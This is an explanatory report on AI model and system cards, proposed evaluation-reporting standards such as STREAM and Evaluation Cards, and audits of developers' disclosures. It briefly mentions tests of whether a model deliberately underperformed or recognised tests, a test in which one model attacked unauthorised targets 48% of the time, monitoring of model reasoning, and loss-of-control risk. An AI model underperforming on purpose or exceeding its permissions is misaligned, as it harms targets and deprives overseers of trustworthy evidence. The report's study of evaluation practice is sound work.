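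"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends reporting results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. Suppose a face detector is tested on equal numbers of lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women. It misses 14% of the darker-skinned women and 2% of each other group. Its overall error rate is 5%, and its rate is 8% for women and 8% for darker-skinned people. A model card that listed results only by sex and by skin type would not show the 14% error rate for darker-skinned women.

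Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data in full, and they did not expect developers to reveal proprietary training methods.

Such a card suits a model built for one task. The researchers wrote two examples, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. In both cases, a reader can easily tell what counts as an error and whom it might harm. A general language model can be used for tasks as different as drafting contracts and debugging software, so its developer can't list every intended use, let alone break down the results for each one by group.

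### From the model to the system

An AI product's behaviour depends on its model and on any other components, such as search tools, filters that block dangerous requests and instructions that the user never sees. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 article from The AI Research Center, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration uses "system card" for a disclosure about a whole AI system, which often combines several models and other components.

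OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. It compared an early version of the model with the released version, so readers could see what the safety training had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, described a faster model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose which of them would answer. The main evaluations covered only some of these models, so a customer could get an answer from a different model than the one tested for a published score.

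OpenAI still uses the term "model card" for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, and in its description of a related safety model. The older term fits because whoever downloads the model builds the rest of the system.

Anthropic's system cards cover a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Anyone can use Fable, which has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations have to apply for access, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains for the next version. Most customers will get Fable, so a test of Mythos can show capabilities that they won't be able to use.

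Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, but its assessment of severe risks from Gemini 4 Argon is in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report first covers the model's safeguards, including monitoring after launch and a trusted access programme, and then dangerous capabilities.

A document's label is a poor guide to its contents. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* argues that developers should keep three records separate: what the model is, how the product is built and how each test was run. The records could appear in one publication if readers can tell which version of the model or product each result applies to. If a company adds web browsing to a product, for instance, its description of the model may still be accurate while its old safety results no longer apply.

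Much of what a developer says about general capability may not be in the card. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's headline scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on topics such as jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, and 28 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Anyone checking the claim that Astra is the "most intelligent" model has to start from the launch page.

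### The Free Systems collection

In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, an average of about 21,600 each. The system cards alone averaged about 30,700 words. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index based on the collection, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, which made it OpenAI's longest but shorter than the average system card.

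Campsie and colleagues found that some cards reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Some focused on capability benchmarks, while others gave more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. Companies often introduced their own tests because existing ones no longer captured what they wanted to measure. This is a good reason for a new test, but it leaves readers with few results they can compare across companies.

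The index covers 28 models, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. Its averages therefore mostly reflect how OpenAI and Anthropic write, and are a weaker guide to the industry as a whole.

A much larger database has the same problem with comparisons. Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which cover at most 3% of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairings of a model with a benchmark. Not every pairing would be useful, since there is no point in giving a maths test to a model that only transcribes speech. But two models chosen at random may well have no benchmark in common.

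### One claim from three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published findings on how much AI speeds up AI development. Comparing them shows how much the conclusions depend on definitions.

Anthropic's threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors in a filing a day later that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the card would have missed the filing's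 conclusion, which was the more important one.

The card includes an outside assessment by METR (2026), which tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence from testing came from a task based on training a small language model as quickly as possible. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR wrote the first draft under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

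That summary gives METR's view as of 23 September. By the time Anthropic published the card, METR had released a fuller assessment that drew on much more internal information. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If this factor measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, the best estimate is just below the threshold and the upper end is well above it. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks Anthropic should have judged the threshold met. Readers can't tell from a plain "not met" how close the decision was.

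EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and rated GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below High. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High in this category means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess this level from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which results counted towards the rating, and other developers could easily adopt the same separation.

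Google DeepMind checked whether its own rate of progress had changed. According to Decrypt, the company said in October 2026, the month of the Argon report, that its internal capability index had continued to rise at a steady rate.

| | Anthropic (Claude Mythos 5.2) | OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Google DeepMind (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability progress | As useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher (2025 framework) | AI significantly speeds up the company's own progress |
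| Test and conditions | METR's tests of an early version, a questionnaire and an interview, among other evidence | A dedicated set of self-improvement tests | Scores of successive models on an internal index |
| Compared with | Fable 5.1, in METR's tests | How researchers worked in 2024 | The index's earlier trend |
| Main uncertainty | METR's estimate for the company is close to the threshold | The rating gives no figure for the size of the speedup | The trend depends on how the company built the index |
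| Conclusion | Not met by this model, but met by the company a day later | Met by Astra, not by Sol | No significant speedup |

These conclusions could all be correct even if AI were equally useful at all three companies. Suppose AI tools let each researcher do 60% more work, but a chip shortage limits the gain in overall progress to 20%. OpenAI might call this High. It would fall well short of Anthropic's doubling, and on Google DeepMind's index it could be too small to distinguish from normal variation between models.

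All three companies also assess biology. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High but not Critical, while Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of its two weapons thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. To test this, Anthropic had teams use the model on harmless substitute projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report, with this model or an earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

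In the virus project, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. With so few people, the share in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 93%. The participants were also guessing what they could have done alone, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but asks what result would have changed it. Anthropic could have answered this before the test, for example by saying that a feasibility score of 6 would be evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Without such a figure, each new model can score slightly higher than the last and still be judged "not there yet".

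The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's report on Argon covers outside testing and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed, then gives the company's conclusion. This order is useful because readers see the main reasons to doubt a low score first.

### Late, thin and missing cards

Some cards appeared after the public had begun using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April, and the card was only a few pages long. Google said the card was delayed because the release was experimental, but that term describes how finished the developer thinks a model is, not whether people are using it.

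OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available. Skipping the card is a reasonable way to save effort on minor releases, but readers then have to accept a claim about the model's capability without the document that would normally support it. A one-page card comparing the model with its predecessor on the main dangerous capabilities would have been enough.

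xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a short model card in August. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, which came out a year later, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. For the earlier Grok models, outsiders had much less to go on in judging xAI's claims.

Developers now often release models in stages, which makes it harder to say whether a card is late. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and released it generally on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The safety report is dated October, so it came out after the partners got access but may have been on time for the general release. A company's own staff may use a model even earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has a section on this internal use.

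A card that appears on time can still contain errors. Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publishing it, because the quotation had come from a different model. Two days after releasing its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable had done best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high". Anyone who had tried to reproduce that result in the meantime would have used the wrong setting. Anthropic listed the changes and their dates at the front of each card.

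OpenAI made a more important revision to the Astra card. On the launch page, the company reported a test of whether models given a difficult or impossible task would attack a target they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0%. Six days later, OpenAI added to the card an explanation of how one such test related to the model's training and a warning that a model with no observed failures might still be unreliable in other settings. Even in the same setting, a model with no failures in 100 independent runs could plausibly fail up to 3% of the time. The launch page did not include the added caveats.

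### Whether longer cards help

At 250 words a minute, an average system card in the Free Systems collection takes about two hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 32 hours. New models also arrive quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks after Argon's general release (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. Few customers or legislators can keep up, so most depend on others to read the cards for them.

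Even a specialist has to skip parts of a system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that many things need to be included "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as expected. Campsie and colleagues admire his very long commentaries and see the need for them as a sign of how hard the cards are to interpret. A company could play down a bad result by putting it on page 200 and still technically have disclosed it.

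The best argument for long cards is that someone usually reads even their later pages. The original *System Card* for Fable 5 disclosed that Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". A short card might easily have omitted this passage. Less than an hour after someone posted the card on the discussion site Hacker News, a reader had copied the passage out.

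The passage also mattered for measuring capability, because an outside tester who asked Fable 5 to design a training system could have got a poor answer and concluded that the model lacked the ability. The tester would have had no way of knowing that Anthropic had limited the model's answer. Two days later, Anthropic changed the description of the safeguard in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such requests now went to one of the company's Opus models, and Anthropic noted that the safeguard no longer differed in kind from Fable's other safeguards.

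Very short summaries tend to leave out the test conditions. Free Systems turned each model's documents into a trading card to make comparison easier. The card for GPT-6 Astra lists an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9 but omits the much lower score the model got with ARC Prize's standard software.

OpenAI publishes a short numbered safety overview of Astra that refers readers to the full card. This is a sensible compromise, since customers can read the overview and researchers can look up the tests. It works best if each claim in the overview links to the result behind it. For example, OpenAI writes in the overview that Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers shouldn't have to search the 28,000-word card to find out how much safer and in which scenarios.

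## Proposed standards for reporting evaluations

Readers could trace a claim to its evidence more quickly if every developer reported its tests in the same form. In medicine, the CONSORT guidelines have for decades listed what a report of a clinical trial should contain, so readers know where to look and can see what is missing. Since 2025, several groups have proposed equivalents for AI.

### STREAM

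The most detailed proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and elsewhere wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The developer, or an outside evaluator that it has hired, supplies the details, and anyone can then grade the report. There are 28 criteria in six groups:

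| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability the test measures and the kind of attacker it would help |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and how far the graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested and which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, with a margin of error |
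| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were and how long they had |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What result would have changed the conclusion |

No single test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones. A multiple-choice test that people have also taken would have to meet 20, including the five on interpretation, which the developer can meet once for all its tests.

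On each criterion, a report earns half a point for giving the minimum details, a full point for also giving all or most of the other details listed, and nothing if it falls short of the minimum. For the number of questions, the minimum is to state how many the model answered. For the full point, a developer that ran only part of a benchmark must also give the benchmark's full length and explain how it chose the questions. Reflection AI's note that it had left out the 172 VCT questions with images would probably earn the full point. STREAM treats a report as adequate for outside scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion that applies.

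A developer gets credit only for information in its own report, so an expert average published in a benchmark's paper does not count unless the developer repeats it. A developer may withhold sensitive details if it states that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. The grade covers only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test, and a high grade does not show that a model is safe.

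STREAM's interpretation criteria address a problem Mowshowitz raised about Claude Mythos 5.2, that readers could not tell what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The criteria require a developer to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion and, for full credit, whether it had put this on record before the test. The developer must also say how long its staff had to consider the results before release, whether they disagreed, and when a later model might reach the next threshold.

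Reed and colleagues applied version 1 to three reports from spring 2025. No later version seems to have appeared, and no developer seems to have publicly committed to following the standard. It also does not fully cover uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model's help. These studies can come closer to real misuse than a set of questions does. In November 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft practices for such studies in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

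### One paragraph before and after

Suppose a developer writes:

> On a challenging virology benchmark, our model scored 61%, below the expert average of 68%. We conclude that it does not meaningfully help people who want to cause harm.

Seven of STREAM's criteria concern the ability and threat, the meaning of the score, the number of questions, the model version, the margin of error, the identity of the experts and the experts' results. A strict grader would give this paragraph half a point out of seven, for the experts' average. "Virology" is a subject rather than an ability, and the "experts" could be students or professors. A version that passes all seven might read:

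> This test measures whether a model can find the error in a failed laboratory experiment with viruses. It is relevant to one threat, a small group with undergraduate training trying to produce a known virus. Beginners often get stuck on such errors, but the test cannot show whether they could carry out the model's advice by hand. We tested the version we later released, with its safeguards switched off. It answered all 120 multiple-choice questions in each of five runs and averaged 61% (95% confidence interval 53% to 69%). Fifteen virologists with doctorates, whom we recruited from two universities, answered the same questions and averaged 68% (62% to 74%). We report averages because they show typical performance. Before testing, we told a government institute that a score below 40%, the average for biology undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks this ability. The model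 scored higher, so this test does not rule out the ability.

The new paragraph is more than five times as long as the original and leaves out its conclusion. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the model may be as good as the experts, and its score is well above the level that would have been reassuring. The developer might have other evidence that the model is safe, but this test doesn't provide any.

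A less careful developer could have set the reassuring level at 65% and still passed, because graders check whether a developer gives a level and a reason for it, not whether the level is right. But readers could see the 65% and object that it is almost as high as the experts' average.

### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers to write more. Reuel and colleagues doubt that many will, because new forms duplicate work and similar documentation has had little uptake. They propose Evaluation Cards instead, a website where software assembles records from existing material. One source is a set of benchmark descriptions that a language model extracts from papers and public catalogues. Another is Every Eval Ever, a public collection of test results and settings. The software has to work out whether "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model. If it wrongly merges two benchmarks,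 it can make scores appear to conflict when they don't.

Each score has a path with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite (a collection that someone publishes together), the benchmark, a split (part of the benchmark) and the metric. GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" becomes:

MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced maths → accuracy

The company Artificial Analysis publishes comparisons of models. With the full path, a reader can see that another "MATH" score came from different questions and that the two scores are not comparable.

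The software then computes four signals:

| Signal | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the tester published basic settings, such as temperature and maximum answer length | Omits other details needed for an exact repeat, such as hardware |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark have an entry (these are unrelated to STREAM's 28 criteria) | A poor test can have a complete record |
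| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the result, and what risks the benchmark carries | Testers describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether reported scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed | Ignores chance |

The weakness of the comparability signal matters most on small tests. On a 30-question benchmark, two lucky correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, enough to trigger a warning. Scores of 90% and 94% on a 10,000-question benchmark would not trigger one, although chance could hardly explain the gap.

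Researchers can see every missing setting, while other readers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The project's principles, set out in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, rule out estimating missing scores and require the site to keep developers' results separate from those reported by others. An empty field counts as a claim the developer has not made, rather than an error.

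Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks, but each model's page has a badge showing the share of its record that is documented. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* gives the example of 14 out of 39 fields, or 36%, and tells developers to treat a low number as "a backlog, not a verdict". Many developers will probably treat it as a grade anyway, and could raise it by filling in the easiest fields first.

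Evaluation Cards can only show what someone has published. They can show that a temperature setting is missing, but the tester still has to supply it. They don't cover whether a score is low enough for a model to be safe, which STREAM requires the developer to discuss. The two therefore complement each other, and a report that followed STREAM would give the Evaluation Cards software much more to collect.

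### EvalCards

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate and simpler proposal with almost the same name, proposes that each developer fill in a short card for a model. The card lists the languages and kinds of input and output tested, and the results for capability and safety. Each result has a row with the ability, benchmark, metric and score. The card separates zero-shot scores, for which the model saw no worked examples, from scores with other kinds of prompt. It also has space for outside risk assessments and footnotes.

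The researchers want the cards to be easy to write, read and find. They recommend a file called evalcard.md for models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a link in the developer's documentation for models that customers use over the internet. Developers would link to a form for challenging a claim, name the team that has to respond and publish a timeline for the team's decisions, instead of having the cards graded.

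Their sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, lists 63 languages and 11 capability results, but its sections for safety tests and outside assessments are empty. A reader can see this in seconds, which would be impossible with a 300-page system card. The drawback of this short format is that the table has no column for the margin of error, the scaffold or the number of attempts. A developer could put these in the footnotes but could easily leave them out.

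### Official and non-profit guidance

Government bodies have mostly issued advice for evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and no final version seems to have appeared since the comment period closed in March. One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urges the agency to make reliability a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough. An average score of 80% on 100 problems could come from a model that solves the same 80 every time or from one that solves a different 80 on each run.

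The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. If evaluators adjust their prompts or grading during the work, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can then tell whether a score comes from the first prompt or the best of 20. Evaluators should also check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

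Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from the country's innovation department and applies to developers as well as outside evaluators. At a minimum, they should state:

- why they ran the test and what kind of use it represents
- what they measured and how
- which model and settings they used
- how uncertain the results are and where they may not apply
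- any conflicts of interest

The last item would have covered OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI did not disclose at first. ISED recommends more detail for systems with greater potential impact, so a chatbot that recommends films would need a shorter report than one that advises doctors.

In 2026 the non-profit Partnership on AI published draft recommendations on what companies should say about AI to a different audience, the readers of their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Under the draft, companies should disclose information if it is material, meaning that leaving it out could reasonably change a reader's decision. Allison-Hope, who advises the Partnership, and Wallace, who works for it, explain the approach in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026). They want companies to report on a regular schedule, with the same topics and methods each time,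 and to say who is responsible for managing risk.

If a company's value depends partly on the claim that its model does expert work, investors have a reason to care whether the evidence supports that claim. Allison-Hope and Wallace think benchmark scores are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. That is probably true of the numbers themselves, but investors still need someone competent to have checked them.

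### Defining what the test measures

Most of these proposals do more to document tests than to get developers to define their terms. Two sample EvalCards, for OLMo 2 and Qwen3, have rows labelled "reasoning". The OLMo 2 benchmarks include DROP, which asks questions about passages of text, while the Qwen3 benchmarks are ZebraLogic and AutoLogi, which consist of logic puzzles. Even if every entry were correct, a reader wouldn't know what "reasoning" means or whether the two cards refer to the same ability.

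STREAM requires a developer to name the ability behind each test and, for full credit, to explain why the test is a suitable measure of it. This works well for a narrow ability such as finding errors in virus experiments, where the name is almost a definition, but it would work less well for "reasoning". Evaluation Cards include a definition of what a benchmark is meant to measure, taken from the benchmark's documentation. That definition reflects what the benchmark's designers meant, which may not be what a company means when it says its model reasons at expert level.

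The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define the construct precisely before they test, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the construct's components separately. An evaluator might define "reasoning" as "drawing valid conclusions from premises stated in English" and state that this excludes mathematics and planning. A developer that published such a definition would find it hard to present the result as evidence of general intelligence.

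However, the Network wrote its guide for outside evaluators. ISED also wants developers to state what their evaluations are meant to measure, but it can only advise them. None of the proposals focuses on launch announcements, where companies make many of their broadest claims. A developer could follow all the proposals in its system card and still call the model its "most intelligent" on the launch page without saying what that means.

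### Reasons for withholding details

Publishing some details of an evaluation would help attackers. A test of weapons knowledge may contain the right answers, and a full account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. ISED therefore distinguishes three audiences. The public can learn how evaluators built and checked a test, perhaps with some made-up examples. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full findings to fix the problem. STREAM also lets a developer black out most of a sample question if readers can still judge the task's complexity.

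This answers most of the security objection, but readers then have to trust the reviewers who saw the details, and those reviewers may depend on the developer for access. A useful statement from them would include what they checked. For example, "We received the prompts" is much weaker than "We received the prompts, reran 50 of the 200 questions and got similar results".

Publishing questions also makes train-test overlap more likely. STREAM asks for only one sample question per test. ISED suggests that evaluators keep some questions private and compare results on the public and private sets. How well this works depends on how many they keep private. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 public questions and 65% on the private ones. With 200 private questions, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 9 points, so the gap is probably real. With only 20, the margin is about 22 points,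 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

Keeping every question secret is safer still, but then outsiders can't judge whether the questions measure what the evaluator says they do. A neutral body could hold the questions instead. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that NIST has started testing models on data it keeps private, beginning with image analysis.

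Developers also worry about helping competitors. Methods for getting the best performance out of a model can be trade secrets, and STREAM does not require developers to publish them. This exception is significant for tests of dangerous abilities, and STREAM again relies on a third party to vouch that the developer tried hard enough to get that performance. Much of what reports leave out is less sensitive. A rival would gain very little from knowing that a test had 120 questions or that a score had a margin of error of 8 points.

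### Burden and immature methods

Following STREAM could take a lot of work. A developer with ten multiple-choice tests, each with a human baseline, would have to meet up to 155 separate requirements, 15 for each test and five on interpretation. Many of the answers would be the same across tests and could appear once. STREAM reports that many criteria took only a few sentences to meet in sample answers, and it provides a three-page template. It is also meant to add little to the effort of running a rigorous test. A developer that has done the work should already know the answers, such as how many times it ran a test.

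Human baselines are harder to obtain because experts are expensive. STREAM allows a developer without one to explain why and offer another comparison. A small company could show, for example, that its model scores below a more capable model from another developer. But STREAM warns of a ratchet effect. If each new model only has to look no worse than the best existing one, the field could reach a dangerous level without any comparison looking alarming.

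Another objection is that methods are changing too quickly to fix a format. ISED expects templates to become more common but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. For ordinary benchmarks, the June 2026 Evaluation Cards paper required two settings for reproducibility, temperature and maximum answer length. The project's website now lists seven items, including the reasoning budget and the number of attempts, so a result reported with complete settings under the old list could be incomplete under the new one.

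Version numbers help with this, since a reader can check which list applied. STREAM also sets standards for how developers report a test, not how they design it, so a company with a better test can still use it. The greater danger is that developers learn to fill in the form without telling readers much. STREAM is meant to prevent this by asking specific questions. For example, instead of asking how a developer made the test, it asks about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers.

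### Evidence before standards

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the discussion of standards should have started with the need for evidence about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Researchers have no settled way to measure this risk, and companies' statements about it are too general to prove or disprove, so she thinks auditing these statements would achieve little. She thinks companies and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

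Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving fast, could help set standards. Outsiders could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that publication has limits. METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

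Her argument is convincing against standards that set how much risk is acceptable or specify which safeguards are enough. It is weaker against reporting standards, because people can ask how many attempts a model had without agreeing on what is safe, and the answers add to the public evidence she wants. But whoever designs a reporting form has to know which details matter. Researchers know many of them for benchmarks, because they have seen scores change with the answer format, the scaffold and the number of attempts. They know far less about how to test whether a model would resist human control, and a completed form could make weak evidence look conclusive. For those tests, outsiders would learn more from detailed records of what the model did.

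## What audits of published reports have found

Researchers have audited developers' disclosures by scoring companies, grading reports on individual models, and collecting published test scores in one database. The company scores and report grades cover models from the first half of 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of them. The database audit, from June 2026, covers both old and new models.

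### The 2025 transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company built its leading model, the model itself, and how people use it. Each indicator comes with an invented example of a good answer and notes on what earns the point.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The team used public sources to write reports for another six, including Anthropic and xAI. The other ten, among them Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, are not in the index. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. Corrections and additions from the companies then raised the average score by almost 10 points, to 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

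Four of the indicators concern capability:

| Indicator | What earns the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | A list of the capabilities the company specifically optimised for after pretraining | 7 (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer) |
| Evaluation | Scores for several capabilities, published when the model comes out | 12 (all but Midjourney) |
| External reproducibility | Open-source code and prompts that let others repeat every capability test | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
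| Train-test overlap | The overlap between the training data and every capability test, and how the company measured it | None |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each earned one point out of four, for publishing scores.

A company can earn the point for the taxonomy indicator by listing the capabilities it optimised in training, without defining "capability". IBM earned it by listing instruction following, reasoning, code, maths and safety, according to the *IBM Transparency Report*, one of the scored reports from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). IBM did not have to define "reasoning", which it supported with scores on two benchmarks. OpenAI submitted a passage from its launch post that praised o3's coding, maths, science and visual perception. CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives no point for this because the passage described what the model was good at, not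 what OpenAI had trained it to do.

That information is still useful. For example, a high score in competition maths is weaker evidence of general ability if the company trained the model heavily on that subject. But a company could earn all four points without defining any ability.

The evaluation indicator is easy to meet, since a company needs only "clear, but potentially incomplete" results for several capabilities. OpenAI's results for o3 included a score of 71% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it later abandoned because of flawed problems and leaked answers. Even so, only four companies had published results for their models' risks by the time of release, compared with 12 for capabilities. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because high capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

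OpenAI got no point for reproducibility because the two public collections of code and prompts it cited did not cover all its tests. IBM got the point because it had used only public benchmarks and named a common program for running them. However, IBM's answer does not list its settings, so anyone repeating the tests would have to find them elsewhere or guess. The scoring rule also puts companies with private tests at a disadvantage, although keeping questions private is one of the best ways to prevent train-test overlap.

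No company adequately disclosed that overlap. IBM replied that it had not measured it for its Granite 3 models but would do so for Granite 4, and OpenAI did not answer. A company that reported the overlap for only nine of its ten tests would receive no credit, so some companies may have measured it for at least some of their tests.

If a report gave the share of test questions that were in the training data, readers could work out how much the overlap could have raised the model's score. Suppose a model scores 82% on 500 questions, and 20 of them (4%) were in its training data. Even if it got all 20 right, its score on the rest would be 81%. If 200 of the questions (40%) were in the training data and it got all of those right, its score on the rest would be 70%.

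The index has two other weaknesses as a guide to capability claims. First, a company can lose a point because the information was hard to find. An AI agent repeated the search for the six companies that had not written their own reports, and found information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The team added what was relevant, but may have missed more. Second, the indicators carry equal weight, so publishing an organisation chart counts as much as disclosing train-test overlap. Alibaba earned two of the capability points and OpenAI one, although OpenAI scored 35 overall and Alibaba 26.

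### Three reports graded against STREAM

The index gives a company one point for publishing capability scores, however well it explains them. Reed and colleagues looked much more closely at the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading every chemical and biological benchmark in them against STREAM. For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers graded separately, and then all three resolved any disagreements. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were not neutral about whether the criteria were right.

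STREAM has 28 criteria, but they count as 23 here because some are alternatives to each other. Of the 23, 8 were met in full by at least one report for at least one test, another 8 were met only partly, and the remaining 7 were not met by any report, even partly.

These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close to them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. All three developers fell far short of the full credit that STREAM requires.

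Reed and colleagues single out three of the unmet criteria. No company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or named a specific result that would have changed its conclusion. For instance, Anthropic's private 33-question test was about biological weapons, but without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts.

Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how they combined. If a model passed the threshold on three of six tests, a reader would not know whether to be reassured. Mowshowitz's similar objection to the Claude Mythos 5.2 card suggests that the gap remains.

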